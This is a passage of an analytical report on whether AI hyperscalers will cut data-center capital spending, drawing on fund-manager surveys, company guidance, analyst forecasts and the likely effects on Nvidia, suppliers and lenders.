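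*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), from the hedge fund website HedgeCo.Net, reports that 38% of managers surveyed named hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely place for a *credit event* to start, while 30% named private credit. A credit event is a default or a similar shock to lenders, and private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks. A manager could choose hyperscalers' bonds while thinking any credit event unlikely, and investors have kept buying the bonds. Managers had already raised a similar worry in September, when 42% named the hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source, and in October, when 39% did.

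Only 3% of the managers expected a recession within a year, so most of those who expected a cut must have thought a hyperscaler would make one while the economy was still growing.

### What net overweight measures

The same managers' *net overweight* in technology shares fell from 37% in October to 12% in November, the largest monthly drop since June 2006.

Fund managers usually measure themselves against a benchmark, such as an index of the world's shares. If technology makes up 30% of the benchmark and 36% of a manager's fund, the manager is overweight in technology. A manager with 25% is underweight. The survey result is a difference between two groups of managers:

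net overweight = share of managers who are overweight − share who are underweight

If 40 managers out of 100 are overweight technology, 28 are underweight and 32 match the benchmark, the net figure is 12%. 财联社 points out that the fall from 37% to 12% is not a fall in technology's share of the managers' portfolios. It also doesn't show how much any manager sold. In a group of 169, the 25-point drop could come from about 42 managers moving from overweight to neutral, or about 21 moving from overweight to underweight.

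Falling share prices alone would have had little effect on this measure, because they also reduce technology's share of the benchmark. If technology shares fell 10% and nothing else changed, technology's share would fall from 30% to about 28% of the benchmark and from 36% to about 34% of the fund, so the manager would still be overweight. A drop as large as November's means that many managers sold or that different managers answered the survey.

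They stayed in the stock market. Managers who were overweight in shares overall still outnumbered those who were underweight by 41 percentage points, and managers' cash holdings fell from 3.9% of assets to 3.6%. Other investors were still buying technology. According to 财联社, technology funds worldwide took in a net $2.6 billion in the week to November 11. The hedge fund Third Point, by contrast, told its investors it had cut its holdings of chip makers, data center companies and hyperscalers.

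### Earlier rounds

The table compares the last five rounds, with gaps where news reports gave no figure. The July figures come mainly from Webull's *Optimism on the Economy Is at a Record* and the August ones from Jones's *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August* (2026). The September and October figures come mainly from two articles on the Chinese site 金融界, *美银9月全球基金经理调查* (2026) and *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026) respectively.

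| 2026 round | Period asked about | Expected a cut | Expected no cut | Net overweight in technology | Named an AI bubble as the biggest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | rest of 2026 | 28% | 61% | 18% | 45% |
| August | rest of 2026 | 21% | 71% | | 32% |
| September | rest of 2026 | | 79% | 30% | |
| October | next six months | 30% | | 37% | 23% |
| November | next six months | 52% | | 12% | 34% |

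August's 71% and November's 52% are not directly comparable, because the question changed as well as opinion. In August the managers were judging the four and a half months to the end of the year, which contained only one more round of quarterly results from most of the companies. The October and November questions each covered about two rounds, including the one early in the new year when companies usually present their plans for that year. A manager could therefore have said no in August and yes in October without a change of mind.

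The fair comparison is between October and November, when the share of managers expecting a cut rose from 30% (about 48) to 52% (about 88). In a random sample, a rise that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but the 52% would have a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points, so it is uncertain whether a majority of all managers expected a cut. The managers surveyed are not a random sample, though, and their total fell from 190 in September to 161 in October, so not all of them answer every month.

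November looks less extreme compared with July than with October. The net overweight of 12% was only six points below July's, and fewer managers than in July named an AI bubble as the biggest risk. November differed from July in the expectation of a cut in spending. In July, managers worried about high share prices but mostly thought the spending would continue.

### What 52% means

A share of managers is not a probability. Had every manager put the chance of a cut at 55%, all of them might have said they expected one, and the result would have been 100%. The same 52% can also come from very different sets of beliefs:

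- If 52% of the managers put the chance at 60% and the rest put it at 10%, the average is 36%.
- If 52% put it at 90% and the rest put it at 40%, the average is 66%.

A small change of opinion can also shift the result a lot. Managers who put the chance of a cut just below 50% in October and just above 50% in November would all have changed their answers.

The managers were also asked about a single announcement by any one company. Suppose that each of the five hyperscalers has the same chance *p* of announcing a cut within six months, and that each decides independently. There is no cut only if all five hold back, so:

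chance of at least one cut = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

With *p* at 13%, the chance that at least one of the five companies will cut is 1 − 0.87⁵, or almost exactly 50%. Someone who sees a 50% chance of at least one cut may therefore think that any particular company has only about a one-in-eight chance of cutting. On the same assumptions, the chance that three or more will cut is less than 2%.

A cut by one company might hardly change the total. If Oracle reduced its latest quarterly spending by 25%, the five companies' $230.4 billion would fall by about 3%, and a 10% increase at Amazon would more than make up for it. Bank of America's clients can therefore expect a cut while its own analysts expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In July, UBS more cautiously forecast that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, as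 Read notes in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Spending would still be about a third higher in 2028 than in 2026, but with average growth of only 6%, at least one of the five companies would quite likely be spending less than the year before.

### Why the decisions are linked

The five companies' spending decisions are linked. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon each depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for more than 40% of their backlog, so trouble at one lab would affect several of them. The five also borrow from many of the same lenders and buy from the same chip makers. Each also watches the others, because a company that builds less than its rivals may lose customers to them.

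To see how these links affect the example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump in demand for AI. Each company is 80% likely to cut spending in a slump and about 5.6% likely to do so otherwise. Each company's overall chance of cutting is still 13%, but the other results change.

| | Independent decisions | Linked decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given company cuts | 13% | 13% |
| Chance of at least one cut | 50% | 32% |
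| Chance of three or more cuts | 2% | 10% |

When cuts tend to come together, there are more months with none and more with several. For a 50% chance of at least one cut, each company's own chance of cutting would therefore have to be higher than 13%. The slump in the example is invented, but the direction of the effect would be the same with other numbers. Investors could also learn from the first cut. If Oracle cut because OpenAI couldn't pay, they would have reason to expect less spending at Microsoft.

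A cut by one company could also lead another to spend more, because chips are scarce and the second company could take the orders the first gave up. This would be more likely if the first company cut spending because of its own finances than if it did so because demand was weak.

### The autumn fall in technology shares

The managers answered just after the shares they were asked about had fallen sharply. On October 30, soon after four of the hyperscalers reported results, the Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, and companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Technology shares fell again in the first week of November. The bank began collecting answers on November 6, and by November 16 the Nasdaq 100 was down more than 4% for the month, according to 财联社.

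News reports gave several causes. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the October 30 fall partly to the scale of capital spending and to concern about free cash flow, which had turned negative at most of the big spenders. A poor forecast from the chip maker Intel also contributed. John blames the falls in the following weeks on worries that data center spending might slow after the November 3 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

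The election result came too late to explain what happened on October 30, though investors may have been anticipating it. Chip shares began falling in early October, before both the election and the hyperscalers' results, and their main index had lost 27% by November 16. Some investors evidently had doubts before the hyperscalers reported, and the election probably added to a fall already under way.

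It also surprised many of the managers. In August only 23% of them expected the Democrats to win both houses. In September 31% did, and 45% thought such a result would push share prices down and bond yields up. If they feared that politicians would obstruct data centers, some of the jump from 30% to 52% may reflect what companies will be allowed to build rather than what customers will pay for. Managers who expected a cut for either reason would have given the same answer.

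Crowding can explain why the fall was so large, though not why it began. When too many investors already own the same shares, there are plenty of sellers and few new buyers once opinion turns. In October the managers' net overweight in technology was the highest since August 2020, and they named chip shares as the most crowded trade. Hedge funds had been selling technology shares in general but putting more into the biggest companies. The seven largest, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, made up 22% of hedge funds' exposure to American shares, up from 14% in June, according to Goldman Sachs figures that 金融界 reports.

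The fall in share prices must also have influenced the answers. Managers whose technology shares have just dropped are likely to be gloomier about the companies, whatever they have learned about those companies' plans. *Big Tech Faces Tougher Scrutiny of AI Spending After Selloff*, from the trade publication PYMNTS on November 9, 2026, found "little evidence of an immediate retreat" in the companies' latest spending plans.

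### How well the survey predicts

None of the five questions about a cut has run its full term, so the managers' answers can't be scored yet. The large majority who expected no cut in 2026 look right so far, unless Microsoft's lower forecast in October, which was due to late deliveries, counts as one. The consensus in August was that there would be no cut and that the Democrats would not win both houses (Baxter, 2026, *Why fund managers are unshakeably bullish*), and the managers were wrong about the election.

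Their opinion of what companies ought to do has been a poor predictor of what the hyperscalers did. In the year after managers first complained of too much investment, the five companies' quarterly capital spending more than doubled. Early in 2026, when about 35% of managers complained, the four largest technology companies planned to spend about $650 billion that year. By October their forecasts added up to $720–740 billion. Companies could ignore such complaints when operating cash flow covered their spending, but they are less able to now that several of them need to sell shares and bonds.

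Bank of America mostly uses the survey as a *contrarian* indicator, on the theory that if nearly everyone has already bought something, few buyers are left and the price is more likely to fall. In October the bank suggested that contrarians reduce their technology holdings, and the shares soon fell. But Hartnett and Shelekhin (2026) had given contrarians similar advice in May, more than four months before the autumn decline began.

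The bank has a similar rule for cash. The managers had held 3.7% or less of their assets in cash on 20 earlier occasions, and shares fell over the next one to three months, according to Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*. These occasions are not all independent, because cash often stays low for several months in a row and the periods that follow overlap. In July and August 2026, for example, it was 3.6% and 3.5%, which would count as two occasions but was one spell of optimism. The rule would also be more convincing with a count of how often shares fell when cash was higher.

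By either rule, November was not a time to buy. Cash was back at 3.6%, and Hartnett said the best times to buy technology shares had come when managers were underweight, which they were not yet. But Bloomberg reports that Morgan Stanley expected the AI spending boom to make 2027 a good year for taking risks, and that Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% within twelve months.

The contrarian argument doesn't apply to capital spending. When it works, it is because the managers' own buying and selling moves prices, whereas a hyperscaler's board decides how much to build. A majority expecting a cut is therefore no reason to think one won't come, but it is only modest evidence that one will, since the managers have read the same results and forecasts as everyone else.

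## Whether the companies will cut

The fund managers who expected a cut may have meant different things. A company can lower its guidance, which is its public forecast of its own capital spending, increase its spending more slowly, or spend less than it did the year before. Microsoft has already lowered its guidance once in 2026. Nearly all analysts expect spending to grow more slowly in 2027, but hardly any expect the hyperscalers as a group to spend less than in 2026.

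### What would count as a cut

In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for the calendar year by 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries" (quoted in Fitzgerald). It hadn't decided to build less, and the late sites will presumably add to its spending when they open. Microsoft spent about $118 billion in 2025, so the lower forecast still means growth of 44%, compared with 48% before the change.

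The larger drop in July, from $190 billion to $175 billion, came from the new treatment of leases and wasn't a cut by any definition. The reason a forecast falls therefore matters more than how far it falls, but the managers' answers don't distinguish forecasts lowered by construction delays from those lowered by canceled orders.

Comparing one quarter with the next can also mislead, because guidance from two of the companies already implies a drop in spending. Oracle, for example, spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter of its financial year and forecasts $90–95 billion for the full year. That leaves an average of about $21–22 billion for each of the other three quarters, at least a fifth less than in the first.

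Amazon's guidance implies a steeper fall. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies other than Oracle spent just over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $132 billion at Alphabet and $86 billion at Meta. Microsoft must have spent about $120 billion, since it expects a little over $50 billion of its $170 billion to come in the last quarter. That leaves roughly $177 billion for Amazon, which still forecasts about $220 billion for the year. Its spending would therefore drop from $78.7 billion in the September quarter to about $43 billion in the December quarter. The estimate is rough, and Amazon may well overshoot, but a fall that large would be consistent with its existing forecast.

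Annual totals can hide a slowdown because they can keep rising after quarterly spending stops growing. The five companies spent $556.9 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. If they spend as much in the last quarter as in the latest one, $230.4 billion, the year's total will be about $787 billion. Spending that amount in every quarter of 2027 would bring that year's total to $922 billion, 17% more than in 2026. For the 2027 total to be lower than 2026's, quarterly spending would have to average about 15% less than in the latest quarter.

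### Guidance for 2026 and 2027

The table shows Fitzgerald's record of guidance for calendar 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| All four | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October figures. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's own estimate. The October range spans $20 billion because Alphabet and Meta each gave a range $10 billion wide.

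Every company raised its spending plans for 2026 during the first half of the year, though higher prices for memory and other parts account for some of the increase. The changes since July have been small. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount.

Only Oracle has given a figure for capital spending that covers part of 2027, because its financial year ends in May. The other companies have described their plans for 2027 without figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald's summary of the four companies' guidance for the year also includes the word "accelerate". Alphabet had already promised an increase by July, when industry watchers expected Amazon and Microsoft to follow, according to *Google TPU surge and Meta capacity push fuel CSP capex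 wave* (Lee, 2026). It repeated the promise in October, after its first two quarters of negative free cash flow.

Words like "significantly" are vague enough that Alphabet could raise its spending by 15% or by 50% and keep its promise. Its contracts are firmer evidence, since it had $213.4 billion of purchases due within twelve months, though not all of that is capital spending. The companies will probably give their numbers for 2027 early in the new year. If one of them announces a large increase that is still smaller than investors expected, some newspapers will probably call it a cut.

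### What analysts forecast

Apollo, an investment firm, has tracked the *consensus*, the average of analysts' published forecasts. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) compares the consensus of September 2025 with the current one. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, which also includes four Chinese companies. The Bank of America figures come from EconoTimes' *Bank of America Sees Cloud Spending Near $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

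| Forecast | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, September 2025 | five hyperscalers | 465 | 495 | 6% |
| Consensus, October 2026 | five hyperscalers | 892 | 1,131 | 27% |
| Fitzgerald, October 2026 | the four without Oracle | 720–740 | about 1,000 | about 37% |
| Bank of America, October 2026 | cloud companies | about 1,000 | about 1,370 | 37% |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | nine, four of them Chinese | 957 | over 1,500 | 60% |

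Bank of America calls its 37% possible, which is weaker than a forecast. Fitzgerald calls $1 trillion likely, barring some serious "pacing" of AI.

Quiroz-Gutierrez cites April forecasts from Bank of America and Evercore, another bank, that AI-related capital spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027. By October, Bank of America expected spending to be close to $1 trillion in 2026, although the two figures may not cover the same companies.

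Analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. In September 2025 they expected the five companies to spend $465 billion in 2026, little more than half of what they expect now. They also expected spending to level off in 2027. These forecasts were too low, but the next ones could be too high. Analysts rely heavily on what companies tell them, so the consensus forecast probably won't show a cut until a company has announced one.

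All current forecasts show growth slowing in 2027. Bank of America expects spending to almost double in 2026 and TrendForce expects it to rise 106%, so even the 60% growth TrendForce forecasts for 2027 would be a marked slowdown. If the five companies' cash spending grew by the consensus 27% in 2027, it would average about $250 billion a quarter, only 8% more than in the latest quarter.

Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* shows consensus forecasts of spending rising from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion by 2030, or about 19% a year on average. Growth can peak years before spending does, but slower growth leaves less room for disappointment. Apollo warns that higher financing costs or political pushback could do more damage when growth is slower. A company that planned to double its spending but cuts the plan by a fifth still spends 60% more than the year before.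 If it had planned to increase spending by 15%, the same cut would leave it spending 8% less.

### The lower forecasts of November and December

On November 11, Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC that spending on data centers up to 2030 might come to $3–4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion she had projected. Over four years, that is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, no more than analysts already count for 2026. If her figure covers the same spending as theirs, growth would have to stop almost immediately. But she was speaking in a television interview and gave only a broad range.

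In December, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending through 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report that cites the Taipei Times. Bloomberg's analysts blamed trouble with construction, financing and permits, along with high government bond yields and weaker credit markets. One of them, Mandeep Singh, said nearly all the conditions that had favored rapid expansion until the middle of 2026 had since worsened.

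Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecasts for the hyperscalers much less, taking 11% off Microsoft's data center spending and 2% off Amazon's. It still expects the combined capital spending of hyperscalers and neoclouds to grow about 40% in 2027, faster than the October consensus for the five hyperscalers. It then expects growth to slow sharply to 7–9% in 2028. UBS also forecast a sharp slowdown in July, with 25% growth followed by 6%.

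A shortage of money will probably affect neoclouds first, because they have no other business to pay for their chips. If they cut back, hyperscalers could spend more for a time, as customers who can't find capacity at a neocloud turn to Amazon or Microsoft.

### The companies' case for building

The companies' best argument against cutting is that they can't keep up with demand. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told the television host Jim Cramer that his company was "10 times oversubscribed for 2027", as Thoelcke reports. Queues like this exaggerate demand, because a customer who can't get chips from one supplier will ask several others, and each of them counts the request. Prices are better evidence, and Oracle's customers paid 20% more to renew, which they are unlikely to have done if they had found spare capacity elsewhere.

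Executives also argue that building too little costs more than building too much. A cloud company that turns customers away may lose them for years, while it can fill spare servers as demand grows. How long that takes depends on the rate of growth. If a company has 20% more capacity than its customers want and demand grows at Azure's latest rate of 48% a year, customers will use up the excess in less than six months. At 10% a year they will need almost two years, about a third of the servers' assumed six-year life. Overbuilding therefore costs little only while demand grows quickly, so the executives' argument largely assumes that the boom will continue.

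Lastly, the companies say they can pay. Jassy has said that Amazon can pay for its plan, and he believes AWS can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. At its latest quarterly rate, AWS's revenue is $184 billion a year. Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of 18% a year over ten years, well below its current 39%, or 40% a year over five years, which very few businesses of that size have ever managed.

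### The investors' case for restraint

Investors reply that the cash is running short. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* points out that the case for lending to these companies depends on their operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. The consensus forecast also puts their capital spending at about $2 trillion by 2030. If both reach that level at the same time, free cash flow will be about zero even though operating cash flow has tripled.

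Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, found in July that analysts expected hyperscalers to generate less free cash flow over five years than they had forecast a month earlier (*Consensus Just Revised Up Capex for Hyperscalers*, 2026). The analysts had raised their forecasts of operating cash flow, but had raised their forecasts of capital spending by more.

The second complaint is that returns are late. In *The Market Is Asking Questions*, Slok (2026) asks whether AI revenue will grow fast enough to cover the cost of capital before the assets lose their value. To see why the timing matters, suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers that last six years, and its investors want a return of 8% a year.

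| Case | Cash the servers must bring in each year |
|---|---|
| Customers pay from the first year | $2.2 billion |
| Investors want 10% instead of 8% | $2.3 billion |
| Customers start paying a year late | $2.7 billion |

The higher cost of capital adds about 6% to what the servers must earn. The year's delay adds 25%, because the servers still wear out on the same date, so slow customers are a bigger threat to investors than higher interest rates.

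There are signs that AI is slow to pay off. According to EconoTimes, Meta expects its AI investments to take longer to pay off than its established business. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds "zero financial payoff" for the rest of corporate America so far. The wording is stark, but it fits the PYMNTS survey, in which hardly any companies outside technology reported a return yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that the finding by Apollo's Slok caused a stir on Wall Street.

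Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* suggests that customers may want unlimited computing power only when it is almost free. The slowdown in spending on tokens doesn't establish this, because spending can fall while use grows. If the price of a token halves and customers use 80% more tokens, they spend 10% less. But the companies need revenue to pay for their data centers, so a slowdown in customers' spending is bad for them even if use keeps rising.

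The investors' third complaint is that a data center may look profitable on its own but turn out not to be if four competitors open similar ones in the same year and rents fall.

### The competitive trap

The companies could all see this danger and still keep building. Suppose two cloud companies can each build slowly or fast. The table shows one company's yearly profit in billions of dollars, using invented numbers. The same table applies to the other company.

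| | Rival builds slowly | Rival builds fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds slowly | 10 | 4 |
| Company builds fast | 12 | 6 |

The company earns more by building fast, whatever its rival does. If the rival builds slowly, the company earns $12 billion instead of $10 billion, because it takes the rival's customers. If the rival builds fast, the company earns $6 billion instead of $4 billion, because it keeps customers it would otherwise lose. Both companies therefore build fast and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had built slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two can't agree to slow down, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply.

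The example also shows how a cut could come suddenly. If lenders grow wary and building fast costs $1 billion a year more, the profits in the bottom row fall to $11 billion and $5 billion, and building fast is still the better choice. If the extra cost is $3 billion, they fall to $9 billion and $3 billion, and the company does better by building slowly whatever its rival does. Small changes in costs or demand can therefore have no effect for a long time, until one more reverses the decision.

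If only one company faces the higher cost, it slows down and earns $4 billion, while its rival builds fast and earns $12 billion. Oracle has the lowest credit rating of the five and is the most likely to be the company that slows down. Amazon or Microsoft might gain as a result.

Whether the five companies are in such a trap depends on demand. If customers want all the capacity that everyone can build, as the companies say, then one company building fast doesn't hurt the others. Two fast builders might earn $15 billion each instead of $6 billion, and neither would have reason to regret building fast. The investors' complaint about rivals is right only if demand falls short of what the companies are building together. Rents for H100 chips first fell, which supported the investors' view, and then recovered, which supported the companies'.

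### Earlier reductions

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable, much of it with borrowed money, well before customers needed it. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the peak of that spending at 1.2% of American GDP in 2000, after which it collapsed. Demand fell short, prices for network capacity dropped and lenders withdrew, so companies that depended on new loans had to stop building. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and WorldCom followed in July.

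The consensus forecast is for hyperscalers to spend about 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. That would make the current boom more than twice as large as the telecom boom, but its size alone doesn't make a similar collapse likely. Most of the hyperscalers have profitable businesses apart from AI, and their chips are in use, whereas much of the telecom companies' fiber was not. The neoclouds look more like the telecom companies. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. Two months are too few to show a trend, and Microsoft and Meta sold $40 billion of dollar bonds within about two weeks that autumn. Lenders seem to have become more selective about borrowers, as one would expect at the start of a financing squeeze.

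Meta cut its spending much faster in 2022 and 2023. In October 2022, with its revenue falling, it forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for the following year. Its shares fell by nearly a quarter the next day. By February it had lowered the forecast to $30–33 billion, and it eventually spent about $28 billion, roughly 12% less than in 2022. The pressure came from angry shareholders rather than lenders, and Meta was free to change its plans within months. In 2024 its capital spending rose to a new high.

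Meta would find that harder to repeat. It now has $121 billion of purchases due in 2027 that it can't cancel, compared with the $135–145 billion it expects to spend in 2026. Not all of those purchases will count as capital spending, but they leave Meta far less room to cut than it had in 2022. Its revenue is also growing by 26% a year, whereas in 2022 it was shrinking.

Microsoft began to pull back in early 2025 by giving up data center leases. In February the investment bank TD Cowen, which had questioned suppliers, said Microsoft had canceled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" in the United States. Microsoft had also stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases, as Meta had done when it cut its own spending, Fortune (2025) reported. A month later TD Cowen said Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over six months, according to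 Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. The analysts thought Microsoft had more supply than it needed to meet its demand forecast at the time, largely because it had decided not to support extra training work for OpenAI.

By October 2025 Microsoft was short of capacity. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," Hood told investors, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), which follows the company for Microsoft's customers. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion that quarter, up from its forecast of about $30 billion, and planned to raise its AI capacity by 80% within the financial year.

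This is the strongest evidence for the companies' claim that holding back hurts them, because Microsoft held back and regretted it within eight months. But it is only one company's experience in a rising market, and the same decision would have looked wise if demand had slumped in 2025. The episode also suggests watching leases and preliminary agreements for signs of the next retreat. Microsoft dropped some of these while its capital spending kept growing, so the quarterly totals didn't show that it was pulling back.

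Reports of cancellations can be exaggerated. When several news outlets claimed that half of the American data centers planned for 2026 had fallen through, SemiAnalysis checked its own records of individual sites. Its forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, and its forecast for data centers built by landlords had changed by less than 5%.

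### Political causes

Politics could reduce spending even if customers and lenders were willing to fund it. 何 reports that Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon partly because of the focus on tighter control of data center construction after the November midterm elections. It expects a modest effect, at most 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon.

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and any law it passes would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so federal restrictions are unlikely to stop much construction within the managers' six months. State and local authorities can act sooner, because they decide on permits, land use and often the price of electricity. A company that is refused a permit usually delays the spending or moves it to another site. If it keeps buying chips while it looks for a new site, its capital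 spending will barely change.

Restrictions would hurt more if many places adopted them at once. The companies would have to compete for the remaining sites, which would raise prices, and investors would wait longer for a return. As the example of the $10 billion of servers shows, a year's delay can make a sound project unprofitable. So restrictions could lead a company to cut its plans even if they didn't forbid any buildings.

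Proposals to slow AI itself are more recent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government power to block risky training and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. He also announced that Anthropic was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. Delays this short would hardly change a hyperscaler's plans, since chips that aren't training a model can serve customers, and Anthropic must pay for its minimum amounts either way. A limit lasting years would matter more, because customers might see less reason to raise their AI budgets if models stopped improving, and the labs would struggle to earn what they have promised to spend.

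A legal limit on building that applied to every company would also change the competitive trap. In the two-company example, each builds fast because it fears what the other will do, and a law that slowed both would let each earn $10 billion instead of $6 billion. Shareholders worried about overbuilding might then welcome such a law, because the companies can't legally agree among themselves to build less. But it would have to cover neoclouds and foreign competitors too, or customers would go to them.

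## What a cut would do

A cut in capital spending would affect Nvidia's sales early. In the three months to October 25, 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's latest SEC filing. That was 52% of Nvidia's revenue and equivalent to about a quarter of the five companies' $230.4 billion in capital spending, although Nvidia's quarter ends a few weeks later and its list of hyperscalers may differ slightly.

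### Nvidia's few large customers

If the hyperscalers bought 20% less, Nvidia would lose about $12 billion of sales a quarter, or 10% of its revenue. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after product costs, so its operating income of $77.5 billion would fall by about $9 billion, or 12%, unless it also cut research and other overheads.

Even flat spending would upset Nvidia's plans. The company forecasts revenue growth of 75% in its next financial year, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). If hyperscalers bought no more than they do now, Nvidia's sales to everyone else would have to grow to roughly two and a half times their present level to meet that forecast.

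Sales to others have been growing at about that pace. Neoclouds, AI labs, governments and ordinary companies bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data center products, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. By Tunguz's growth rates, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center sales fell from about 69% to 56% over the year. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*, called the broader demand the toughest rebuttal yet to those who see an AI bubble.

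The two groups overlap, which weakens the rebuttal. A neocloud may buy chips to rent to Microsoft or Meta, and OpenAI rents from both neoclouds and hyperscalers. A slump at one lab could therefore reduce orders from both groups.

The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* disagrees with Estrada and warns that some of those customers may buy less over time. Nvidia's figures for individual buyers support the claim of growing dependence. Three buyers accounted for 34% of revenue in fiscal 2025, and two accounted for 36% in fiscal 2026. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three accounted for 44% (16%, 15% and 13%), according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*.

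These buyers may not be hyperscalers. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report, defines a *direct customer* as one that buys from Nvidia itself, which can be a manufacturer that puts the chips into servers for someone else. One such manufacturer may serve several hyperscalers. Customers based in Taiwan bought $42.3 billion of products in fiscal 2026, but Nvidia estimates that about three-quarters of its data center sales to them went to users in the United States and Europe. The hyperscalers' 52% share is therefore a better guide to the effect of a cut than the concentration among direct customers, which mostly reflects how few companies assemble the servers.

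Hyperscalers could also buy less from Nvidia without spending less in total. Google and Amazon pay less for chips they design themselves, so a company trying to save money might keep ordering those and trim its Nvidia orders first.

If only one company cut its spending, others would probably take its place in the queue for chips. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that demand was "much greater" than the 70% growth the company was forecasting, and that supply was the limit. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the recovery in rents for older chips also suggests strong demand. If several companies cut at once, their orders would be harder to replace, because the queue consists largely of the same companies and their tenants.

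### Orders further down the chain

Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. At its latest rate of sales, Nvidia spends about $29 billion a quarter on making its products, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production. If revenue grew as fast as Nvidia forecasts, they would cover a little under two years. The commitments prepare Nvidia well for growth, but if orders fell suddenly, it would have to take parts it couldn't sell or renegotiate with its suppliers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

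For companies that supply Big Tech's suppliers, slower growth in spending can be as bad as a cut. Suppose a memory maker has ten production lines that each last ten years, so it replaces one a year. If demand for memory grows 30% in a year, it needs three more lines and orders four in total. If demand stays level the next year, it orders only the one replacement. The firm that builds the lines loses three-quarters of its orders, even though the memory maker sells as much as before. Data center builders and power equipment makers face a similar risk, because most of their work comes from new sites.

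Investors in memory makers have already reacted to the possibility. On October 15, when no hyperscaler had announced a cut, South Korea's main share index fell 7.57%, with sharp losses at the country's two big memory makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Gibson (2026), relaying an analysis by the research firm GlobalData in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*, attributes the fall to doubts about AI investment and to persistent American inflation.

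### Lenders and neoclouds

A hyperscaler that cuts its capital spending still has to pay for computing power it has already agreed to rent, so neoclouds and their lenders would feel little effect at first. They would have trouble later, when contracts ended or a customer failed, because hyperscalers with spare capacity would be competing for the same tenants.

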